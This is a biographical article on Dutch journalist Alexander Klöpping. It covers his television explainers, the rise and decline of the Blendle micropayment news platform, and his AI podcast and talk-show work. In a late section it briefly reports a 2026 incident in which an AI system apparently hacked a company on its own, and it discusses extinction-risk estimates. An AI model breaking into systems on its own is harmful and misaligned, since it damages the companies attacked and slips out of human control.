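# Alexander Klöpping: from technology journalist and Blendle co-founder to AI podcaster

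## Early career: technology journalism and television

Alexander Klöpping (born 1987) is a Dutch journalist and entrepreneur who became known for explaining technology on the television talk show De Wereld Draait Door. He later co-founded Blendle, a platform that sold newspaper and magazine articles one at a time, and since 2023 he has presented a weekly podcast on artificial intelligence with Wietse Hage. His role in the Dutch debate on AI is to explain the technology to the general public, which he learned to do on television more than ten years before ChatGPT appeared.

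### From gadgets to journalism

At 16, Klöpping started an online business called The Gadget Company. According to the speakers' agency Speaker Ideas, it brought remote-controlled helicopters and underwater scooters to the Dutch market and drew national media attention. The agency earns money by booking its speakers, so it may overstate the company's success, and it gives no sales figures.

In 2005 Klöpping went to the United States to study. He spent half a year at a Democratic-leaning university and half a year at a Republican-leaning one, and took part in campaigns for both parties. Back in the Netherlands he studied new media at the University of Amsterdam and wrote a thesis on Barack Obama's presidential campaign. According to Speaker Ideas, the thesis was about fan culture and new media. Studying a campaign as fan culture means treating its supporters roughly like a band's fans, as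 people who make their own videos, recruit their friends and organise without waiting for instructions. Obama's 2008 campaign suited this approach because it ran its own social network, where volunteers could form groups, plan events and raise money.

From March 2008 Klöpping wrote for 925.nl, the website of Jort Kelder, a financial journalist who had previously run the business magazine Quote. He became an editor there a few months later and stayed until June 2009. Speaker Ideas calls him editor-in-chief, but "editor" is the safer description. He continued to work with Kelder, producing and presenting internet news for Bij ons in de BV. The biographical entry *Jort Kelder* lists that programme under 2010 and another, Kelder & Klöpping, under 2019.

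His other work in these years reached very different audiences. He wrote for Emerce, a trade publication for the internet industry, the general news site NU.nl and the weekly Vrij Nederland. He also wrote every second Wednesday for nrc.next, a morning paper aimed at younger readers, and presented internet news for the school television service of the public broadcaster NTR, which made an economics series for pupils in pre-vocational secondary education. He could assume that Emerce's readers knew what a browser was and why advertisers cared about it, but teenage pupils and much of the audience of an early-evening talk show might know neither.

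### At the table of De Wereld Draait Door

De Wereld Draait Door (DWDD) ran every weekday from October 2005 to March 2020. The title means "the world keeps turning" and, figuratively, "the world is going mad". Matthijs van Nieuwkerk hosted it at a large table in Amsterdam, with a co-host who changed each broadcast. The programme lasted a little under an hour and featured news, politicians, artists, television bloopers and a live band. Only the eight o'clock news had more viewers on Dutch television.

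A technology item on DWDD therefore reached viewers who had tuned in for a singer or a politician, and the explanation had to make sense to them within a few minutes.

Klöpping had worked in television since 2009 and became a regular at the table as the programme's technology expert. *Imagineers* (2016), a promotional video series The Next Web made in partnership with the City of Amsterdam, also describes him as an editor for the programme, which would mean he helped make it as well as appearing in it. The series gives no dates for that job.

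In some of his items he demonstrated devices, including the iPad, Apple's tablet computer, and Kinect, a camera that Microsoft sold with its Xbox game console. Both came out in 2010, and both are easier to show than to describe. A Kinect player holds no controller, and when the player moves an arm, the figure on the screen does too. Anyone can see what an iPad does, but a newcomer may wonder why a person who already owns a phone and a laptop would want a third screen. Watching somebody use one helps explain this in a way that a list of specifications does not.

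Klöpping also commented on the rise of social media, privacy policies, WikiLeaks and the attacks by Anonymous, which were harder to explain because there was no object to show. WikiLeaks is a website that publishes leaked documents, and in late 2010 it began to release a huge collection of American diplomatic cables. Several payment companies then stopped processing donations to it. In response, people acting under the shared name Anonymous flooded those companies' websites with so many requests that the sites became unreachable. To follow the story on the evening news, a lay viewer needed to know how a source could hand over files without giving a name, and why a website that sold nothing needed a credit card company. It also helped to know that the attacks overloaded the websites and that nobody had broken into them.

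Klöpping also wrote a book about WikiLeaks, *WikiLeaks, alles wat je niet mocht weten* ("everything you weren't allowed to know"), which the Amsterdam publisher Prometheus released in 2011, while the story was still in the news. Its Open Library catalogue record, *WikiLeaks* (2011), describes the 136-page book as a history of the site's origins and background. In 2013 he joined the committee of recommendation of Publeaks, a Dutch foundation that opened a channel that September for sending documents to the media anonymously.

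Klöpping called his expertise "relative", though he was happy to call himself a nerd. In or shortly before March 2011, the free newspaper De Pers printed an interview with him under the headline "Ik ben geen autoriteit" ("I am not an authority"). Other media still consulted him on matters large and small, including the iPhone's alarm clock, which he discussed on Ruud de Wild's radio show.

*Alexander Klöpping and the Myth of Expertise*, an interview with Klöpping about expertise, appeared on Masters of Media, the blog of the new media master's programme at his own university in Amsterdam. Its English introduction calls him a Dutch celebrity and says the rest will be in Dutch because translating him would waste fine language.

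A generalist who learned about a device last week may explain it better than the engineer who built it, because he still remembers what was confusing. But the host and other guests on a talk show usually know less than he does, so they are unlikely to challenge his mistakes or excessive enthusiasm. The risk is greater with a new product than with a news event, because a lively demonstration of an iPad is also free publicity for Apple. Klöpping's disclaimer in De Pers is honest about the limits of his expertise, but it does little for viewers who never read it and saw him only as the programme's invited expert.

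### Three lectures on Silicon Valley

In 2012 the programme began a series of specials, DWDD University, in which an expert lectured to a general audience. The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, who led the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gave the first two lectures, on the Big Bang and the smallest particles. Klöpping, then 26, gave the next three under the title De Wereld van Klöpping ("Klöpping's world").

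| Date | Lecture | Subject | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2013 | 1.0 | Silicon Valley's past | 586,000 |
| 3 May 2013 | 2.0 | Silicon Valley's present | 466,000 |
| 10 May 2013 | 3.0 | Silicon Valley's future | 536,000 |

The lectures included a good deal of reporting. According to BoxOfficeBuz's *DWDD University*, Klöpping travelled to the area to make reports and interviews for the three episodes. The summary opens by pointing out that Apple, Google, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all made their great inventions within a few kilometres of one another. This is a good introduction for newcomers, who know the five names from daily use but have probably never thought about how close together the companies are.

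The audience fell by about a fifth in the second week, then regained somewhat more than half of that loss in the third. Klöpping's lectures on the business history of Silicon Valley averaged about half a million viewers, roughly half as many as Dijkgraaf's two lectures, which drew 991,000 and 1,056,000. Klöpping's three figures are the lowest on record for the series up to the end of 2016. The next lowest is 645,000, for a 2015 lecture on Shakespeare. The season may explain some of the difference, since every lecture that passed a million aired between November and March, but it cannot explain all of it, because Dijkgraaf drew 991,000 in the middle of May.

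In the week of the third broadcast, a viewer named Vincent Driessen shared the first two episodes on a personal blog, with subtitles he had made from his own transcripts so that "the whole world" could follow them (Driessen, 2013).

The third lecture covered three technologies to expect from Silicon Valley "in the coming years", according to the episode guide on TheTVDB, an online database of television programmes. They were Google Glass, the personal drone and the self-driving car. The guide's Dutch and English texts differ on the drone. In the English text it takes its owner on holiday and does the shopping, while in the Dutch text the owner takes it along on holiday and it may "perhaps" do the shopping later. The Dutch version is the more sensible forecast and presumably the original.

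Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a camera and a tiny display. According to the guide, its wearer would be permanently connected to the digital world. Google had begun shipping prototypes to selected buyers weeks before the broadcast. It stopped selling them to consumers in January 2015, after many people had objected to being filmed by wearers, and dropped the business version in 2023. Meta has had more success with the idea. It has sold camera glasses under the Ray-Ban brand since 2021 and added a model with a display in the lens in 2025.

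The more modest part of the drone forecast came true quickly. Small camera drones for amateurs were already on sale in 2013, and people do take them on holiday. Shopping by drone came later and in a different form. Wing, a sister company of Google, opened a delivery service in Canberra, Australia, in 2019 and later began delivering Walmart orders in Texas. In these services, a company flies its own aircraft from its depot to the customer's garden, and customers do not send out personal drones to shop.

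The Dutch text makes its boldest claim about self-driving cars, saying that in Silicon Valley they had long ceased to be a thing of the future. This was correct in a narrow sense, as Google had been testing such cars on Californian roads since 2009 with a person behind the wheel. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, did not open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. By 2025 it was also carrying paying passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles. This forecast has held up best of the three, though anyone watching on 10 May 2013 who hoped to buy such a car faced a long wait.

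Scoring these predictions would be unfair, because an episode guide exists to attract viewers and "the coming years" is too vague a deadline to miss. In all three cases, a prototype already existed when Klöpping made his programme. He was right that the machines were real, but progress was slow because bystanders did not want to be filmed and because moving from supervised to unsupervised self-driving cars takes years of testing.

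### Universiteit van Nederland

In the same year Klöpping helped set up Universiteit van Nederland ("University of the Netherlands"), a lecture series that puts talks by Dutch academics online. Some accounts name him as the sole founder, but Erasmus Magazine's *Receiving education online*, written before the launch, names both Klöpping and Marten Blankesteijn, with whom he would also start Blendle.

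The two founders took the idea from American universities that had begun to offer their courses on the internet. They wrote on the project's website that some Dutch professors could hold an audience's attention, and that it was a shame "only a few students" ever heard them. Universities could put forward their best lecturers, who would then speak at Paradiso, an Amsterdam concert hall. The founders were looking for engaging speakers, and a distinguished publication record does not guarantee that skill.

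Erasmus Magazine asked students in Rotterdam whom they would send. One picked the marketing professor Stijn van Osselaer because he was funny and used current examples. Several named Payal Arora, an assistant professor who had won a teaching award in 2011. Arora liked the plan for a reason beyond open access. She argued that putting a lecture online forces the lecturer to think harder about how to engage people. Online viewers, like television viewers, can leave a dull lecture after a minute, while students who have to pass the exam will sit through it.

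The project has continued long after the programme that made Klöpping famous ended. In February 2026, it founded a publishing house with Maven Publishing to publish science books for a broad public (Veerkamp, 2026, *Universiteit van Nederland en Maven Publishing maken samen wetenschappelijke kennis toegankelijk*).

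## Blendle: selling news by the article

Klöpping and Marten Blankesteijn were building Blendle while setting up Universiteit van Nederland. The idea was Blankesteijn's. According to *History*, a page copied from Blendle's employee handbook, he was looking at a magazine in a bookshop in 2011 and was annoyed that he had to buy the whole issue to read one article. He called his plan MyMagazine and discussed it with people in the media, including Klöpping, who was not convinced. Klöpping changed his mind in 2012 after seeing the first sketches, and the two set up an "office" on a staircase in Nemo, a science museum in Amsterdam.

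Both founders were journalists. Blankesteijn had started as a reporter for a national newspaper at 19, according to Speakers Academy's *Marten Blankesteijn*. The agency calls him Blendle's CEO, but the company's own press release of October 2014 gives that title to Klöpping. Klöpping was already known from television and usually spoke for Blendle in the foreign press. According to the handbook, talks with publishers only became promising once there was a prototype to show and Klöpping had joined.

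### The trouble with paywalls

Many newspapers were putting up paywalls, which block an article until the reader pays. To read a single story, people had to register on the newspaper's site, enter card details and usually subscribe, then repeat this for the next newspaper. Klöpping thought the effort put people off more than the price did. In CJR's *Blendle reaches 1 million users, but is it here to stay?* (2016), he said the obstacle was "that it takes more than two seconds to buy something". The founders pointed to iTunes, Apple's music shop, which had persuaded people to pay for songs they could easily get for free.

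Blendle's first outside money was a public grant of €75,000, awarded in December 2012 by a Dutch fund for the press, according to Stimuleringsfonds voor de Pers' *Subsidies Tijdelijke subsidieregeling Persinnovatie 2012* (2012). (The handbook page mentions €100,000 in September 2013, which may be a mistake or a second grant.) Five publishers had agreed to take part by the time of the 2012 award. The fund found the app's social network, where users could follow one another as on Twitter, its most innovative feature.

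Blendle opened to the public on 28 April 2014, and the founders promoted it on De Wereld Draait Door. *Poll* (2014), from the trade site inct, complains that the interview gave them about ten minutes to advertise their company, and that the host asked a mildly critical question now and then but accepted every answer. The founders claimed that newspapers would not lose any subscribers to Blendle, because people would keep their own paper and buy the occasional article from others. They also expected to reach people under forty who read no newspaper.

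### How a purchase worked

New users registered once for all publishers and received €2.50 in free credit. Once that ran out, they had to put money into a virtual wallet. The app showed each article's headline, first few lines and price. Publishers set the prices, from €0.09 for a short item to €1.99 for a long feature. Articles often cost about €0.25, so the free credit covered about ten of them.

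When a user opened an article, Blendle automatically took the price from their wallet after a few seconds, and they could leave before then without paying, The Next Web reported. Dissatisfied readers could claim their money back within 24 hours but had to explain what was wrong with the article, according to Business Insider in June 2015. Refunds gave publishers a reason to avoid misleading headlines, since they would earn nothing from disappointed readers who claimed their money back.

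The publisher kept 70% of the price and Blendle 30%, so a €0.25 article earned the publisher 17.5 cents and Blendle 7.5 cents before tax. Once a user had spent the price of a full issue on its articles, Blendle unlocked the rest of that issue. It also showed readers subscription offers from publishers and took no fee if they accepted, according to Quartz's *There's actually a startup that is making micropayments for journalism work*. Blendle gave up some income this way, but it needed the publishers' goodwill because a service with only a few newspapers would have had the same fault as a paywall.

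### What readers bought

Readers mostly paid for background. Klöpping told Digiday in autumn 2014 that straight news hardly spread on social media, while in-depth articles and long profiles did well (*At Blendle, the iTunes-for-journalism, 'growth is very rapid'*, 2014). Two years later, Blendle's American editor also said that analysis and long features were the most popular. This makes sense because a reader can find out for free that a minister has resigned, but may have to pay for a good explanation of why.

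On one Wednesday in December 2015, the popular articles in the Netherlands included one about Shell's new director, an analysis of a parliamentary decision and a long story about a child with a Dutch mother and a Moroccan father. The long story cost 89 cents, which suggests that readers would pay well above the usual price for a story that interested them. Business Insider, which reported these examples in *This 'iTunes for journalism' startup is coming to the US*, disclosed in the article that its owner, Axel Springer, was an investor in Blendle.

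Blendle's selection of articles also mattered. Its newsletters brought in most of its traffic, and the editors on its American team together spent 12 to 20 hours a day reading to find articles to recommend. Lette van der Ham studied Blendle's users for a thesis at Erasmus University and found that they consumed news much as they did elsewhere. But Blendle organized an enormous supply of news, which, together with the single wallet, made paying more attractive.

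### Investors, Germany and the United States

In October 2014 The New York Times Company and Axel Springer, the German publisher of Bild and Die Welt, invested €3 million in Blendle. The founders kept more than 75% of the shares. According to the press release, which Nieman Lab published, the investors would not see other publishers' sales figures and their own newspapers would get no special treatment. Blendle had to promise this because it also sold articles from its shareholders' competitors.

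Blendle opened in Germany in September 2015 with more than a hundred titles, including nearly all the major newspapers and magazines. Fortune (2015) found this impressive but not very surprising, since Axel Springer was one of Blendle's owners. By December, Blendle had 550,000 registered users in the Netherlands and Germany.

Blendle entered the United States in March 2016 with 20 publishers, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, and admitted only 10,000 users at first. The market was harder because Americans could read a great deal of good journalism online for free, while Dutch and German publishers kept much of their printed work off the open web. Klöpping therefore changed the sales pitch, telling Nieman Lab (2016) that Blendle would present itself to Americans mainly as a way to discover good stories. He also argued that free copies elsewhere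 did little harm, because few people who are offered an interesting article in an app will search for the headline on Google.

In an interview with Fortune (2016), Klöpping left open whether micropayments would become a source of income in their own right or only lead readers to subscriptions.

In August 2016 Blendle announced its millionth registered user. Registrations were a poor measure of sales, since anyone could sign up and read about ten articles on the free credit. Klöpping said in both 2014 and 2016 that about one in five new users went on to pay or connect a credit card, but he declined to say how many articles Blendle had sold. By 2017 the number of Dutch users had stopped growing, and only 150,000 of the more than one million registered users, at most 15%, had ever paid for an article, according to Nieman Lab (2023).

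Blankesteijn left the same year. In an interview with himself, quoted in inct's *Oprichter Blendle vertrekt* (2017), he explained that he had been working 80 hours a week and did not want to be a part-time boss. He had told his colleagues months earlier and gradually handed over his work, and he remained a shareholder. As he left, Blendle gained two new investors, the Japanese media company Nikkei, which owns the Financial Times, and the Amsterdam fund INKEF Capital.

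### Why the quarters did not add up

Klöpping said in June 2019 that Blendle was "still not making a profit", as quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Dutch news aggregate website Blendle ditches pay-per-article service*. Blendle then had about 50 employees, some 100,000 people who bought single articles and 60,000 subscribers to Blendle Premium, which it had added in 2017.

By a rough estimate, Blendle's income from single articles must have been small. It had paid publishers €8 million in five years. If all of that was their 70% share, readers had spent about €11.4 million and Blendle had kept about €3.4 million, or less than €0.7 million a year. That is under €14,000 a year for each of its 50 employees, before any spending on offices, servers or advertising. The true figure may differ because the €8 million probably includes subscription revenue, which Blendle may have split differently.

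Blendle lost €3 million in 2018. It kept 7.5 cents from a single article sold at €0.25, so it would have had to sell 40 million more articles a year to cover that loss. That would have been another 400 for each of its 100,000 paying readers, or more than one a day.

Publishers did not earn much either. The weekly Vrij Nederland did best, expecting about €200,000 from Blendle in 2016. It had a weak website and an ageing readership, and its publisher pointed out that the alternative was to earn nothing. At the daily de Volkskrant, Blendle brought in less than 1% of revenue. New Skool Media, a magazine publisher, made about €30,000 in its best year. The company behind the newspaper NRC earned as much from Blendle as from roughly 400 of its own subscriptions, when NRC alone had 241,000 subscribers.

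### The argument over micropayments

Many companies had tried this before Blendle. Digiday's *Why micropayments for news schemes struggle to take off* lists Beenz, BitPass and Peppercoin among the failures. Frédéric Filloux, who edits the media newsletter Monday Note, gave three reasons in 2014 for thinking Blendle would fail too.

- Free articles were abundant, above all in English.
- A newspaper is a bundle in which popular sections pay for expensive ones. In his example, baseball coverage pays for the bureau in Kabul. If readers buy only the articles they want, that support disappears.
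- A newspaper would earn less from each reader. Someone who swaps a €30 monthly subscription for five articles a week at €0.50 pays only about €10 a month, of which the publisher receives €7.

The third point depends on who the buyers are. The publisher loses €23 a month on each former subscriber and gains €7 on each buyer who never subscribed. The founders insisted that their readers were new, and the evidence partly supports them. About two thirds of users were under 35, and the head of the German publisher Gruner+Jahr said that Blendle did not appear to take away existing subscriptions. Filloux discussed his objections with the founders and decided in 2015 that the model deserved a test after all. Twipe's *Digital kiosks struggling to keep European publishers on board* (2018) concluded that he had been right the first time. Twipe sells software to newspaper publishers and so has an interest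 in readers going to them directly, but Blendle's accounts also support that conclusion.

David Karger, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a different objection in *3 micropayment platforms to help fund the future of news*. He considered having to click a button for each payment a significant obstacle. Blendle had removed the button, but its readers still saw a price beside every headline and had to decide whether the article was worth it, whereas subscribers decide at most once a month whether to keep paying.

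The Winnipeg Free Press, a Canadian newspaper, is a useful comparison because it sold only its own articles and had no middleman to pay. It charged 27 Canadian cents per article. After about eight months, 4,300 readers had bought at least one, and they were spending around $2 a month on average, Nieman Lab (2016) reported. That comes to about $100,000 a year, and income was still below that level after three years, although the newspaper did learn which readers to offer subscriptions. So Blendle's low sales were not simply the result of its 30% commission or poor management.

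Kevin Anderson, who writes a newsletter on digital media, puts more of the blame on the company. He thinks it focused too much on payment and missed the chance to become a large news aggregator, an app that collects articles from many sources. He may be right, but he does not explain how such an app would have earned more from publishers who already distrusted middlemen.

### From single articles to subscriptions

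In 2016, Wouter van der Meulen, the publisher of Vrij Nederland, had predicted that Blendle would have to offer access for a fixed amount because Spotify and Netflix had accustomed people to paying that way. Philippe Remarque, the editor-in-chief of de Volkskrant, agreed that readers would prefer it but thought it would be suicide for publishers. Klöpping said at the time that he did not really care whether people paid per article or a fixed amount, as long as they had one way to pay for articles across the web.

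Blendle Premium cost about €10 a month and gave subscribers a daily selection of newspaper articles and access to magazines. In June 2019 Klöpping announced that Dutch customers would no longer be able to buy single articles from 1 August. "Quarters per article will not make a difference," he said. According to *Blendle wordt helemaal premium* (Veerkamp, 2019), he made the change because subscribers were more loyal, brought in more money and spent 22 minutes a day on Blendle, against 8 minutes for people who bought single articles. The keenest readers were probably the first to subscribe, which weakens the comparison. The financial argument was stronger, since one subscriber paid as much each month as someone who bought 40 articles at €0.25. Klöpping expected to break even at 100,000 subscribers.

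Publishers had begun to object as soon as Premium appeared. NRC, which had been there from the start, announced its departure in early 2017. inct's *Waarom het 'supersympathieke' Blendle niet de redding van de journalistiek werd* (2020) quotes NRC's editor-in-chief, Peter Vandermeersch, who explained the problem by subtracting VAT from the monthly €9.99 and dividing the rest among 120 titles. At the Dutch VAT rate of 21% then in force, that leaves about 7 cents per title before Blendle takes its share. A popular newspaper could hope for more than an equal portion, but hardly for anything close to the price of its own subscription.

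New Skool Media also left Blendle in February 2020. Its director, Erwin van Luit, had liked selling single articles, though this had not made the company rich. He told the trade magazine Villamedia that under Premium he feared losing subscribers to Blendle and no longer knew who his readers were (Huijzer (2020), in *New Skool Media stopt met deelname Blendle*).

Klöpping had long argued that people want particular articles or journalists and care little about the newspaper. He may have been right about readers, but publishers had reason to be alarmed that their distributor held this view. They accepted single-article sales, which brought in too little to sustain Blendle, but resisted the subscription that might have sustained it.

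### The sale to Cafeyn and what came after

By July 2020 Blendle had 50,000 paying subscribers and 30,000 trial subscribers, so it was further from its target than before. On 30 July Cafeyn, a French subscription service for newspapers and magazines, announced it was buying Blendle for an undisclosed sum. Klöpping owned 25% of Blendle. "We are good at technology but less good at being commercial," he told de Volkskrant, according to DutchNews.nl's *Online newspaper kiosk Blendle is taken over by French peer* (2020).

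He also presented the sale as a way to grow. According to NL Times' *Former startup darling Blendle sold to French company* (2020), he had been looking for an investor to fund further expansion abroad when he came into contact with Cafeyn. The combined group had more than 2,500 titles and about 1.5 million users. Klöpping stepped down as CEO and joined the board, but in January 2021 he announced that he would leave at the end of the month. According to Silicon Canals, he wrote that he did not yet know what he would do next and needed to leave before he could think freely about it.

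Blendle lost its remaining large Dutch newspapers in March 2022, when DPG Media, the publisher of de Volkskrant, withdrew its titles. Blendle had gone to court to make DPG stay, but lost.

Germans and Americans could still buy single articles, though the American selection was shrinking. In August 2023, the American site sold articles from that day's Los Angeles Times for $0.25 and the Financial Times for $0.49, but its newest articles from The Washington Post dated from 2018. Cafeyn's CEO, Ari Assuied, told Journalism.co.uk that very few people used the service and that readers now expected unlimited access, as they did with music and films (Granger (2023), in *Blendle shuts down micropayment model due to "very limited user base"*). Cafeyn ended single-article sales on 4 September 2023 and gave customers another month to spend their credit or exchange it for a voucher.

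## The turn to AI after ChatGPT

Klöpping was interested in AI at least two years before ChatGPT. Since 2016 he has presented POM, short for "Een podcast over media" ("a podcast about media"), with Ernst-Jan Pfauth, a co-founder of the journalism platform De Correspondent. In October 2020, a few months before Klöpping left Blendle, the newspaper Het Parool reported that a "robot" had written that week's POM episode.

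The robot was a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had opened GPT-3, the best-known model of the time, to selected developers that June. It had no chat window. A user typed an opening, the model continued it, and somebody usually had to pick out the good parts. When The Guardian published an opinion article by GPT-3 in September 2020, its editors assembled the piece from eight attempts. A machine-written script was a good subject for two presenters who talked about media every week, but few of their listeners could have used such a model at work the next day.

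OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a browser could now type a question in Dutch and get an answer. By spring 2023 Klöpping and Pfauth were discussing AI on POM, and in March they founded POM Press, a publishing house for books about media, technology and how technological change affects society. On 14 June Klöpping and Wietse Hage started Poki, a separate weekly podcast about AI. Its name comes from the Dutch for "podcast about artificial intelligence".

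### From Poki to AI Report

The presenters promise to make AI understandable, keep up with the news and turn big breakthroughs into practical uses, according to Pod Engine's directory entry, *Poki*. By June 2026 they had made 132 episodes, about one every eight days for three years. An average episode lasts an hour and twenty minutes.

The episode of 7 May 2026 covered Klöpping's trip to the Chinese city of Shenzhen and whether Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had suddenly become good. Two weeks later he built a website with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The guest was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who wrote a book about the threat technology companies pose to democracy and wants governments to restrain them. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which sells AI to offices, has also been a guest, so listeners hear from both technology companies and their critics.

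Hage is the podcast's co-presenter and also works on AI Report, which was at first only the name of a newsletter. Reletter's *AI Report* lists four authors: Klöpping, Hage, Pfauth and Xiang Yu Yeung, a filmmaker who edits the newsletter. Some issues are free and others are for paying subscribers. In autumn 2024 one issue opened with ChatGPT's new ability to search the web, another with tools that make learning fun, and a third with what Donald Trump's election victory meant for AI. Shorter items covered AI's energy use and a robot that had sold a work of art for a large sum.

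The podcast took the newsletter's name in early 2025, though Pod Engine still listed it as Poki more than a year later. It also has listeners in Belgium, where it ranked seventh in Apple Podcasts' technology chart in 2026, three places below The New York Times's Hard Fork. Chart positions do not measure audience size, for which the podcast's makers have better figures.

One Belgian admirer is Thomas Vervaet, who advises businesses for VLAIO, the Flemish government's innovation and enterprise agency. In VLAIO's *Co-intelligentie*, a podcast about a book on AI, he called Klöpping one of his great heroes in the Dutch-speaking world. He recommended AI Report because, he said, it is concrete and practical but also includes more philosophical thoughts about the future.

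### Sponsors, subscribers and lectures

Advertising pays for part of the podcast. On 6 February 2025 it began carrying a one-minute item from DEPT, a marketing and technology agency whose clients include Google and Netflix. The item ran every week until 24 April and five more times by 10 July. DEPT's staff, including its head of marketing, presented it and promised real stories and no hype.

In the last of these items, they described a client that used AI to check marketing texts for legal risks before the lawyers saw them. DEPT claimed that this raised the share of texts that were right first time by 90%. This is hard to judge without a starting figure, because a 90% rise could mean going from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

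DEPT sells AI projects to companies, and many people listen to AI Report to learn what AI could do for them at work, so the sponsor benefits when the presenters make AI sound useful. That does not prove that DEPT influenced what they said, and a podcast about AI will naturally attract advertisers who sell it. But listeners can easily mistake an advertisement in the form of a short lesson for part of the programme, especially when the presenters promise to explain what works in practice.

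Paying newsletter subscribers give the makers a different incentive, because a subscriber who wastes an afternoon on a bad tool may cancel. Klöpping also gives lectures through speakers' agencies, and television appearances are good publicity for that work.

### Mollick's four rules

Klöpping wrote the foreword to the Dutch edition of *Co-Intelligence*, a book by Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. The English subtitle is "Living and Working with AI", and the Dutch one promises only "working smarter with AI". Mollick gives his readers four rules:

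- Try AI on everything you do, because only practice shows where it helps.
- Keep a human in charge of the process and responsible for the result.
- Treat the AI as a person, and tell it what kind of person to be.
- Assume that today's AI is the worst you will ever use.

Vervaet illustrated the third rule with a job interview. An employer who asks a chatbot for five interview questions will get obvious ones about strengths and weaknesses. The questions improve if the employer first describes the situation, for example that the candidate has five to ten years of experience in human resources and that the company wants its staff back in the office after years of remote work. He also knew of start-ups that had a chatbot play each member of their board in turn to rehearse a pitch.

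This is the kind of advice AI Report gives, and people can use it without knowing how a language model is built. The third rule, talking to a program as if it were a colleague, helps people get better answers, but those who do it all day may start to believe the program really is one. Klöpping's critics later accused him of encouraging that belief on television.

### Office jobs, agents and China

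Since 2024 Klöpping has been a regular guest on Eva, Eva Jinek's talk show, which the broadcaster AVROTROS makes for the main public channel. The show airs at seven in the evening from Monday to Thursday. In items titled "AI met Alexander Klöpping" ("AI with Alexander Klöpping"), he again explains technology to a talk-show audience.

His subjects have become more serious since the iPad. In March 2025, discussing AI in warfare, he said that "the big tech companies want to cooperate in war". He had grounds for saying so, because a month earlier Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

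In January he spoke on BNR, a business radio station, about jobs that people can do by video call. Someone who can do a whole job through a screen receives and sends words, images and files, which an AI model can also do. In April he showed on Eva how AI could take over an office job by setting up a "marketing agency Eva".

The demonstration was a clever choice for television because viewers could watch the work appear, as they had once watched a Kinect player move a figure on a screen. But people who stage such demonstrations choose tasks that the software handles well. A real agency also has to find clients, notice when one is unhappy and take the blame when a campaign fails. The video-call test is a much better guide to which jobs AI could do than to when employers will trust it with them.

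Klöpping also has a free personal newsletter with tools, tips and insights. In early 2026 he wrote there about what he called the "Oh Shit" moment, when a person first sees an AI agent do something for them. Agents, which came well after ChatGPT, can carry out tasks by themselves, such as booking a ticket or changing a file, whereas a chatbot only answers. He wrote that everyone who has had the moment recognises it, and that it divides people. Of the five issues that Reletter's *Alexander Klöpping* shows, this one drew the most reactions from readers. It is also his plainest account of why AI impresses him.

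He is still enthusiastic about gadgets. A later issue was headlined "Try this AI necklace. Really, you don't know what you're missing". It also featured a 22-year-old woman who had first tried to give up her smartphone at 17 and had failed dozens of times since.

In spring 2026, Klöpping went to Shenzhen to ask what people in the West misunderstand about Chinese technology. He concluded that the city is no longer a factory and now attracts research and development in everything to do with hardware, a conclusion the podcast's episode description calls uncomfortable. One of the people he asked was an investor in hardware, robotics and AI. An investor like this knows the companies well but also gains when foreigners think highly of them. Klöpping's conclusion is also about hardware, and a country can lead in robots without having the best language models. In 2013 he had presented self-driving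 cars to Dutch viewers as the future of Silicon Valley, and 13 years later he told his newsletter readers what he had seen from one in China.

The podcast's titles don't reliably reflect his opinions. The title of the Shenzhen episode includes "the last invention comes in 2028", but the forecast is attributed to Anthropic. The phrase goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, because it could make the rest. The question for the 28 May 2026 episode was whether all Dutch people should get AI for free.

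Anyone can already use a basic chatbot for free, so that question is mainly about the stronger, paid versions. At €20 a month for each of 18 million residents, they would cost €4.3 billion a year before any discount. The argument for spending some of that money is that people who can pay will otherwise learn to use the best tools first. The objection is that much of it would go to subscriptions nobody uses.

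### The hack and the "Klöpping chore"

On 10 September 2026, Klöpping appeared on the programme Eva to explain a computer break-in. An AI had hacked a company entirely by itself for the first time that summer, according to AVROTROS's *Alexander Klöpping over de gevaarlijkste hack in onze geschiedenis* (2026). The programme called it the most dangerous hack in our history and quoted Klöpping as saying "It is insane what happened". The NotPetya attack of 2017 did more damage, costing companies around the world some $10 billion, so the programme's description makes sense only as a warning about what such systems might do next.

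Eight days later, eleven academics, programmers and writers answered with an open letter in Vrij Nederland, *AI-specialisten* (2026). Klöpping had once written for the magazine, and it had earned more from Blendle than most. Felienne Hermans, a professor of computer science education at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, had joked in a group chat that it was time for "Klöpping-corvee" again (corvee is Dutch for a chore such as washing up). After each of his appearances, she and her colleagues hear from worried relatives, and the next day from journalists asking how things really are.

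The signatories think Klöpping's story is one-sided and goes almost unchallenged. They say he lacks the right expertise, which he had half admitted in 2011, and takes up room that specialists could use. They would like Jinek to invite a philosopher to explain what intelligence is, or a historian to talk about ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that users saw as human. They also write that until recently he always had a cheerful story about a nice new app. That is unfair, because he had been talking about war and lost office jobs on the same programme since spring 2025.

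They add that television is good for his brand. They do not mention his sponsors, which would have given them a more concrete case. Six of the eleven list their own books under the letter, and three of those books were due out that week or the following month. Like Klöpping, they have something to sell, though this does not make their arguments worse.

Their most serious objection concerns human extinction. They report in Vrij Nederland that Klöpping spoke about the chance that AI will exterminate people and said some scientists even have a specific prediction. He named no source. The signatories suspect he meant an Anthropic employee who put the chance at about 10%, and they say nobody can find a justification for that number.

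Klöpping was right that such predictions exist. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance at 10% to 20% within thirty years. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The critics are right that these numbers are personal judgements, and that no one has calculated them from data as an insurer calculates the risk of fire. A presenter who mentions the predictions should add a sentence saying so.

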